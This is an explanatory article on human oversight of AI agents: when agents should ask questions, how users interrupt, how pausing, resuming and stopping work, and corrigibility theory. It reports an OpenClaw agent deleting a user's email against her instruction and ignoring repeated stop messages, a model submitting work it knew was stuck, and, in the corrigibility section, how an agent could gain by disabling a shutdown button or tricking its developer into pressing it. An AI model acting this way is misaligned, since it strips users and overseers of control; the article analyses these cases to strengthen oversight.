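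However, the assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful. It implies that an agent's horizon for 80% success is about a third as long as its horizon for 50%, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. Later analyses of such data concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If so, checks should be close together at first and then further apart, as Bautista-Gomez and colleagues recommend for machines whose failure rate falls over time.

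*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. If some tasks are hard throughout and others are easy throughout, agents fail most of the hard ones early. The runs that last are then mostly easy ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same early steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

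Experience with the agent on similar work is probably a better guide. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate of the agent's success rate and updating it after each check. If the starting estimate is equivalent to 9 successes and 1 failure, the estimated success rate is 90%. After 40 successful steps, it rises to 98% and checks become less frequent.

This works only if the reviewer catches the failures, because every missed mistake goes into the record as a success. If 5% of steps are wrong and the reviewer notices 14% of those, the agent appears to fail on 0.7% of steps, and the square-root rule makes the interval about 2.7 times too long. A team that has measured its catch rate with planted mistakes can correct for this by dividing the observed error rate by the catch rate (0.7% / 0.14 = 5%).

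## Pauses started by the agent and by the user

An agent can stop and ask when it finds that a request has two meanings, and a user can interrupt when they see the agent heading the wrong way. Checks can't be scheduled for these moments in advance, so these pauses happen only if the agent or the user notices a problem.

### What a question is worth

Horvitz's rule takes the value of asking as given. Decision theorists calculate that value from how the answer would change what the agent does. The agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden of asking. That gain can be no larger than the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the agent could learn the truth before acting.

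Suppose the developer's request that an agent "clean up old branches" has only two possible meanings. The table gives invented figures for the time people lose if the agent guesses wrong.

| | Developer meant local branches only | Developer meant local and server branches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes local branches only | 0 minutes | 4 minutes (the developer has to ask again) |
| Agent deletes both | 600 minutes (colleagues redo their work) | 0 minutes |

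Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the developer meant both. Deleting only the local branches then loses 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 minutes on average, and deleting both loses 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes. If the agent doesn't ask, it should delete only the local branches, even though the developer probably meant both. A reliable answer would save the 3.2 minutes, so the agent should ask if the question takes up less of the developer's time than that.

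More generally, if p is the chance that the developer meant only the local branches, the answer saves, on average, the smaller of 4·(1−p) and 600·p minutes. A one-minute question saves more time than it takes when p is between about 0.2% and 75%. A five-minute question never does, because the agent can always delete just the local branches and lose at most four minutes. If either wrong guess would lose 600 minutes, the answer would save an average of 120 minutes at the same 80% belief. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask in both cases, and would also stop to ask about minor choices, such as what to call a temporary file.

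Users sometimes give wrong answers. For a yes-or-no decision, *CAPTURE* (2026) shows that asking is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of a mistake exceeds the user's chance of a wrong answer by more than the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If the agent would be wrong 20% of the time and the user 5% of the time, the burden has to be less than 15% of that harm.

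*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if the answer cannot change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its possible actions. Authorisation belongs on that list because an agent can be certain what the developer wants and still lack permission to do it.

### Estimating what the user wants

The calculation needs a probability for each meaning, and users don't supply one. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates these probabilities. The model lists things the user might want, assigns each a probability, and writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given that answer. The software then calculates how much asking the question would improve the agent's best action on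 average and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive.

Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. The method has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to state how bad each mistake is compared with a question. That was easy in the tests, where a correct diagnosis scored 10 and a correctly guessed animal scored 1, but it would be much harder for a team's shared branches.

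Other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does for agents that use tools. But an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting what the agent should do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions. With one model, the uncertainty-based methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based method for similar accuracy. In a separate test on household tasks, the value-based method satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

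Their method also accounts for corrections the user may make afterwards. When a simulated user could make these with little effort, the agent asked fewer questions and needed less help overall. The same reasoning supports deleting the local branches first and letting the developer ask for more, but not sending an email the agent is unsure about, since the correction would come too late.

Developers can also train an agent to judge when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. It was right about whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions.

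Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search existing records, ask a person or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

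p·α·(1−α)^k / (1 − p + p·(1−α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, a fourth search has an 8% chance, because the answer probably isn't there, and asking may now be the better option. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, since it can keep working while it waits for the person to answer. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

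### Whether agents ask when they should

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks that an agent can hardly ever complete without asking for help. Each task has three to five gaps. For example, one request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who gives a useful answer only if the question is about one of the gaps.

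The benchmark measures precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about. It combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%. The score penalises asking too many questions as well as too few.

In April 2026, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, they solved 67% to 85% with all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask. Newer models do far better. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the April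 models. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved.

Part of the improvement may come from training. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified missing information and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raised the expected reward if a question had more than a one-in-four chance of success. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped on software tasks. However, every task in the benchmark has something missing, the agent is told that a person is available, and that person never gets tired. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model will leave a busy user alone when the request is clear.

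A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran the tasks 20,160 times with five models in four harnesses. They judged every run against the full instructions, including the parts the agent had not seen.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
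| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that weren't told the constraints finished as often as agents with full instructions, but they almost always broke a rule. Real users also leave rules unstated, and their colleagues suffer the same damage whether or not the agent was told the rule. Still, it seems harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about, and the designers had put tempting forbidden tools within reach.

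Questions would have repaired little of this, because the agents seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had then performed as well as it did with full instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Changing the harness could therefore lead the same model to ask many more questions, or many fewer.

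### Early answers and late discoveries

An answer helps the agent less once it has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by giving agents missing information at set points in a run. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from the instructions for long tasks. The table shows how often agents solved a task at least once in three attempts when the missing information was the task's goal.

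| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks using online tools | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 50% of the way through | 44% | 67% |
| 90% of the way through | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run. This is roughly true for the short tasks, but in software repair, an answer given 90% of the way through the run still helped a lot. On a third set of tasks, simulated office work, timing made no clear difference. Each late-answer result in the table is based on only about 20 task-model pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

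Agents often can't see what information is missing until they have looked around, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss some. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible compromise is for the agent to explore without changing anything and then ask before its first edit. In the branch example, it would list the branches, see that some are on the server and ask which ones the developer meant.

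Agents in the study by Gulati and colleagues did not do this reliably. In 100 sessions per model on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came about halfway through on average. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task had something missing, so the 52% rate alone doesn't show that it asked too much.

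### What happens in real use

Anthropic's February 2026 study covered millions of interactions from two sources to examine how often agents ask and users interrupt in ordinary work, which benchmarks can't show. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow a whole session and see when it stopped. On its public API, which other companies use to build agents, it could examine only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

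The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The study found that experienced users used automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted Claude more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted.

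The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
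| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as plan review may have affected how often Claude asked. The rising number of questions suggests that Claude had some sense of when a task was hard, but it doesn't show that Claude asked about the right things.

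Users interrupted by far most often to supply context or corrections. None of the five listed reasons is specifically about preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The reasons were similarly mixed in Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, where 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, 54% a poor approach, 51% changes beyond the request, and 34% a risky or destructive command. People appear to interrupt mostly to get the work they wanted, and less often to prevent damage.

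### Do experienced users really monitor more?

If Anthropic is right that experienced users have moved from approving to monitoring, users who turn off prompts are still supervising, which would be reassuring. But Anthropic also offers other explanations for the figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users monitor the agent. New users also started with prompts on by default, so some of the later change may just be people adjusting their settings.

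Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test code before release. Even if programmers become good at monitoring agents, people who use agents for legal or medical work might not, since checking that work can take as much expertise as doing it.

The figures have other weaknesses. The trends cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning. The two trends are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who turned on automatic approval also interrupted more.

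Some interruptions may replace refusals. A new user who dislikes a command can reject it at the prompt, but someone using automatic approval has to interrupt to make the same correction. The interruption rate would then rise even if people corrected the agent as often as before.

Two other results in the study do not suggest closer monitoring. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On the public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers such estimates upper bounds. Less involvement may be reasonable when an agent is succeeding. To test for closer monitoring, researchers would need to record whether users were looking at the agent's work and how many of its mistakes they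 caught.

### When neither side pauses

An agent works out the value of a question from its own beliefs, so it won't ask when it is confidently wrong. Suppose the agent in the branch example is 99.9% sure that the developer meant both local and server branches. By its own estimate, deleting both loses 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 minutes on average, which doesn't justify a one-minute question. If developers who phrase the request this way mean only local branches 20% of the time, the real expected loss is 120 minutes, but the agent can't detect the error from its own calculation.

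In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, the GPT models usually failed by acting on wrong beliefs. They noticed gaps in their knowledge so rarely that having someone to ask made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the problem more often but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. Thinking for longer may not help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher effort settings, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answer. An external guard, such as the one built by Chen and colleagues, can ask on the agent's behalf, but it can also be confidently wrong.

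Interruption could catch some of these mistakes, because the user may know that the agent's belief is false, but only if the user is watching. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

Watching a 45-second turn is easy, but hardly anyone will watch for hours. If a user looks at the agent for one minute in every 30, they have about a 3% chance of looking when a mistake happens. Otherwise they take about 15 minutes on average to look again, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 90 more actions. The user can still limit damage that builds up slowly, provided they recognise it, but they have almost no chance of stopping a single command that deletes a database in a second.

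An agent's own questions are also less useful during long runs, because there may be nobody to answer them. An agent that asks at 2 a.m. has to wait until morning, find something else to do or guess. When several agents run at once, they also compete for the same person's attention. Wang and colleagues show that the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue, including how urgent each task is and whether its agent has other work. In their simulations, coordinating the agents this way cut the combined penalty for delays, searches and questions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules.

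Before an overnight run, it would make sense for the agent to explore the task while the user is still there and ask about any gaps it finds. If it finds another gap during the night, it could postpone the work that depends on the answer until morning and continue with the rest.

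## Stopping, redirecting and resuming a running agent

When an agent asks for approval, the program running it can save its progress and shut down, and another program can resume the task when the person answers, even hours later. The resumed agent may repeat something it has already done or act on an approval that no longer fits the situation. Stopping an agent permanently is harder than pausing and resuming it, because the person may have to stop it in the middle of an action.

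### How a pause works

Strands Agents' *Interrupts* sets out the steps for Strands, an open-source framework for building agents. Its example is an agent that deletes old files.

1. The model requests the deletion tool and names the files. Before the tool runs, the framework calls a short piece of code that the developer has attached to that moment.
2. The code checks which tool the model requested. For a deletion, it raises an interrupt containing the list of files, and the agent loop ends.
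3. If the developer has set up storage, the framework saves the state of the interrupted agent.
4. The application shows the person the files and asks whether to delete them.
5. The application sends back the answer with the interrupt's ID. The framework reloads the saved state and runs the code again, this time with the answer. Either the tool runs, or the model receives a message that the user refused.

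The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for developers, follows much the same cycle. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the SDK can turn the paused run into text, which the application can keep in a database so that no server has to stay running. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, saves the state under an ID and, according to LangChain, waits indefinitely. *Interrupts*, part of the AG-UI protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, treats the pause as the end of one run and the answer as the start of another. Together, the two runs record what the agent proposed, what the person decided or edited, and what happened.

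A pause may hold back only the action that needs an answer. In Strands, other tool calls that the model made at the same time still run. If an agent asks to delete shared branches and to email the team that they are gone, the email could go out while the deletion is still waiting for approval.

### What goes wrong on resuming

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes, and after a pause it restarts the whole node instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If a node emails the team about a planned cleanup and then pauses to ask the developer for approval, the team gets the email twice. If the node pauses for three questions in turn, it runs four times and sends the email each time.

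LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node. Otherwise they should be idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Marking an invoice as "pending" is idempotent, but paying it is not. Moving the payment after the approval still leaves some risk of paying twice. If the node paid the invoice and then crashed before finishing, a retry would pay again unless the payment system recognised the duplicate.

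Conditions can also change while the agent waits. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. In the branch example, a colleague might add work to a branch after the agent has asked to delete it. The harness could save the ID of each branch's latest commit (its most recent saved change) with the request, and refuse to delete any branch whose latest commit has changed by the time approval arrives. Such a check catches only the kinds of change the developer anticipated.

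An agent may change while a run is paused if someone updates its tools or instructions. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the paused run so that the matching version of the agent can resume it.

An approval can also be applied to the wrong action. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within a node. If the code skips the first question when it resumes, the second question receives the first one's answer, so a yes to "Archive these files?" could approve "Delete these branches?" OpenAI's SDK avoids this by tying an ordinary approval to one tool call's ID, but it also lets people approve a tool for the rest of the run. Someone who does this when the agent uses the shell to list branches has also approved any later shell command that deletes them.

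The person also has to see the same action that will run. In February 2026, the OpenClaw project, which develops an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, fixed a flaw that could let a hidden command run under misleading approval text. Similarly, when someone edits a request in AG-UI before approving it, the edited version completely replaces the original, so no part of the agent's version can remain unnoticed.

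If an agent waits indefinitely for approval, it won't run the action without permission, but someone may eventually approve a request that is weeks out of date. AG-UI lets developers set an expiry time, after which an answer produces an error. The agent can then make a new request based on current information. An expired request should never count as approval, because the action would then run unless the user objected in time, and they might be asleep.

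Forgotten requests can hold up other work too. AG-UI requires a user to answer or cancel every open request before sending anything new in a conversation. OpenAI's SDK, by contrast, can carry out approved actions while others are still pending.

### Changing the task partway through

Resuming is harder for the agent when the person has changed the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with InterruptBench, which adapts 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into a first request and a later message, and the researchers checked the results. The later message could be an addition (a missing detail), a revision (a correction) or a retraction (a dropped requirement).

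Each agent first worked on the original request to the end. The researchers then replayed its actions up to the 60% mark, inserted the new message and let the agent continue from there. For comparison, they also judged the uninterrupted run, which never received the new message, against the final request.

The table shows the results for additions. Success rates are calculated from the paper's task counts. Output tokens, the pieces of text a model generates, are a rough measure of expense.

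| Model | Success without the update | Success with the update | Change in actions per task | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 55.2% | −1.0 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 44.2% | +0.8 | +22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 38.2% | 0.0 | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5% | 29.7% | +0.2 | +20% |
| Qwen3 | 8.5% | 26.7% | +0.4 | +13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.5% | 21.8% | −0.5 | +3% |

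The agents used the new information without taking many extra actions, but even the best model failed on nearly half the tasks. Revisions gave similar results for the Claude models, with success rates of 37% to 54%, compared with almost zero without the correction. Retractions made less difference to the final success rate and mainly helped agents finish sooner.

Zou and colleagues also measured how quickly agents adapted. If τ is the number of actions an agent takes after the interruption before it succeeds, the success curve is

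SR(k) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ k) / (total number of tasks)

For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. The other models' curves also flattened after about 10 actions. An agent that is still struggling well after a correction is therefore unlikely to recover by itself, and leaving it running may use many more tokens. On tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the update, the update added an average of 2,624 output tokens.

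In one example, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route. An agent may acknowledge a correction without acting on it, so its reply is weak evidence that it has made the change.

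In a separate test, the agents needed up to three later messages to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5% of tasks with none of the messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. Each message supplied something the agent needed, so these gains don't show that interrupting an agent more often improves its work. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to one task out of 165.

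Newer models have replaced all six and would probably do better, since they have improved so much at asking for missing information. Products are also making corrections easier to deliver. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for September 2026 describe a way to correct GPT-6 Astra's work before the model has finished responding. However, InterruptBench only tests whether an agent can use new information, and none of its messages told the agent to stop.

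### Why stopping is harder than pausing

A developer can place a pause just before an action, but a user who notices a problem may press stop halfway through a tool call. Agno's *Cancelling a Run* explains that cancelling in Agno, another agent framework, records a request to stop, and the run ends at its next checkpoint. An operation already in progress may finish, and cancelling doesn't undo any effects outside the framework.

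Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database by copying each one and then deleting the original. If it stops after 400, neither database is complete. The user then has to decide whether to finish the move or reverse it, and needs an accurate log to do either.

The agent that the user is trying to stop may also have passed work to other agents. Eino, a framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, lets one agent use others as tools. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* explains that cancelling a run affects only the main agent by default, and advises developers who are unsure to leave out the option that also cancels subagents. That is poor advice for a safety stop, because a subagent that keeps running could do the damage the user was trying to prevent.

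Closing the window may not stop the agent either. The stop function in LangChain's *StreamStopOptions* normally cancels the run on the server, but developers can set it to disconnect the user and leave the agent working. Background processes can also outlast the run that started them. In OpenClaw, the user has to end these separately, and the *FAQ* says to ask the agent to do it.

Some agents automatically run skipped or interrupted tasks when they restart. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general office work, they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Cowork would automatically run a skipped task once the app reopened. A user who closed the app to prevent a task from running would only have delayed it. OpenClaw now also resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart.

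Automatic recovery is useful after a crash, but it shouldn't restart a run that a person deliberately stopped. The software therefore needs to record why a run stopped. Strands Agents uses "interrupt" for a run that is waiting for a person and "cancelled" for one that somebody called off, so an application can resume the first and leave the second stopped.

### Stop categories from industrial machines

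Engineers who build industrial machines must decide whether a stop should be immediate or orderly. The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for the company's robot arms. The agent equivalents in the table are analogies, not part of the standard.

| Category | What happens to the machine | What it could mean for an agent |
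|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Kill the agent's processes and withdraw its access immediately |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, and then power goes off | Bring the current step to a safe point, then end the processes and withdraw access |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and power stays on | Stop at a safe point and keep the session and access ready for resuming |

A category 0 stop is not always the safest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the robot can leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. The company uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. Similarly, an orderly stop makes little sense for an agent if the software that would carry it out may be compromised.

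According to *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is not. Most pause buttons for agents resemble category 2. Pressing Escape in Claude Code, for example, leaves the agent's access intact. This is convenient for correcting an agent, but it isn't enough if an attacker has taken control of it.

Eino lets developers cancel an agent immediately, after the current model response, or after the current tool calls. The last two options can wait forever if a model or tool hangs, so CloudWeGo recommends a time limit, such as five seconds, after which Eino cancels immediately. Even an immediate cancellation is weaker than a category 0 stop, because it ends the run but doesn't withdraw the agent's passwords or access tokens.

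Whether to wait for a safe point depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose waiting takes t seconds, the agent does h dollars of damage per second in the meantime, and an abrupt stop leaves a mess that would take H dollars to clean up. An immediate stop is better when

h·t > H

If an agent is wrongly deleting five emails a second and each takes a dollar's worth of work to recover, waiting five seconds to stop it adds $25 of damage. An abrupt stop is clearly better here because each deletion is complete in itself, so stopping leaves no half-finished work to clean up. But if an agent is halfway through a legitimate database update, letting it finish does no harm, while an abrupt stop might leave an hour of repairs, or $90 at the wage assumed earlier. Users can't do this calculation in an emergency, so developers should choose each tool's default way of stopping in advance.

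A robot arm can't keep working without power, but any jobs an agent has started on other computers will carry on after its own processes end. The closest equivalent to cutting an agent's power is to withdraw its access to every system it can reach, but this won't recall a message it has already sent.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to a post reproduced by Willison, Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked well on a small test inbox.

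Yue messaged the agent from her phone at 6:00 p.m. to ask what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and afterwards told the agent that it had not stopped until she killed all the processes there. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

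According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the model's limited context, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent later apologised for violating the instruction and promised not to do it again. The apology is little evidence of the cause, because a model can apologise for breaking a rule as soon as someone reminds it of the rule. The promise was not a safeguard, because it was only more text in the conversation.

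Compaction explains why the agent started without permission, but not why it ignored three messages telling it to stop. Most likely, OpenClaw did not recognise them as stop commands. The software aborts a run when the user sends one of a list of phrases as a separate message. According to OpenClaw's release notes, a test release dated the day after Yue's post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. OpenClaw did not mention Yue in the notes, but the new phrases clearly resemble her messages.

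The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's messages should now abort a run. But "stop deleting my email" is not on the published list. By default, OpenClaw passes unlisted messages to the model the next time it calls the model, and whether the run stops then depends on the model. A frightened user shouldn't have to remember the right phrase, and a stop button that is always visible would be more dependable.

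### Instructions and enforced stops

Yan uses the incident to argue that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's request to wait was part of the model's context, so it worked only while it stayed there and the model followed it. An approval gate in the harness would have survived compaction, because the harness checks each tool call whatever is in the model's context. The table compares several ways to restrain an agent like Yue's.

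| Control | What carries it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirm before acting" in the request | The model | Compaction removes it, or the model doesn't follow it |
| "Stop deleting my email" in the chat | The model | The model receives it too late or carries on anyway |
| A recognised stop phrase or a stop button | The software running the agent | The phrase is not on the list, or background processes continue |
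| An approval gate on deletion | The harness | The agent deletes email through a tool that the gate doesn't cover |
| Killing the agent's processes | The operating system | A saved or scheduled task starts again |
| Withdrawing access to the mailbox | The email provider | The provider has already accepted the delete commands |

Yue's agent worked through shell commands, so a gate would have had to cover those rather than a dedicated "delete email" tool. Giving the agent read-only access to the mailbox would have been simpler, since it only had to suggest which emails to delete.

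Instructions are still useful because they can express conditions that software can't easily check. A user can tell an agent to ask before deleting anything that "looks sentimental", which no permission setting covers. But if breaking an instruction would do serious damage, the user also needs a control that works when the model loses or misinterprets the instruction.

An agent must not be able to disable or change the control that stops it. OpenClaw often has broad access to the user's computer, so it may be able to change its own settings or restart a process that the user has killed. A stop control is more secure if it runs under a separate account or on another machine, where the agent has no permission to change it.

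## Whether an agent has reason to accept interruption

A stop control's resistance to tampering matters less if the agent has no reason to tamper with it. Whether the agent has a reason depends on its goals and how sure it is of being right. Researchers have mostly studied this with mathematical models of ideal agents. One result, which also applies to ordinary approval prompts, is that an agent that shares its user's aims gains from waiting for a careful reviewer but not from waiting for one who approves at random.

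### Why a goal can favour avoiding the stop button

An agent that scores points only for finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish the task once it is off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite this incentive. Such an agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate the people in charge. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and makes sure that people can stop any new agents it creates.

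One remedy is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button, but it is hard to choose how many. In the invented example below, finishing the task is worth 10 points and there is a 30% chance the developer will press the button. The agent can also give up 1 point to disable the button or to trick the developer into pressing it.

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Trick the developer into pressing it |
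|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | **9.0** | −1.0 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.0 | **14.0** |

If the agent gets no points for shutting down, it does best by disabling the button. If it gets 15, it does best by getting the developer to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If an agent can affect how likely a press is, a low enough reward for shutting down gives it a reason to make a press less likely, and a high enough reward gives it a reason to make one more likely.

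At 10 points, the agent has no reason to do either. This approach, called utility indifference, is fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that an agent might gain slightly from getting rid of the button, for example by using its computing resources for something else, and even a trivial gain would be enough to make it do so. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a button that breaks.

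Soares and colleagues are also doubtful about penalising the agent for tampering, because it would still have reason to look for kinds of tampering the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent is considering an action. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the agent doesn't. The agent can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait for the person to allow the action or switch the agent off.

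Suppose the agent thinks deleting a set of old branches has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits for a rational person to decide, that person allows the deletion when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

In general, acting is worth E[U], the average value of the action, and deferring to a rational person is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower. Deferring is strictly better than acting or switching off whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, for the same reason that a clarifying question can be worth asking.

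People make mistakes, though. If the person decides wrongly with chance e, deferring is worth

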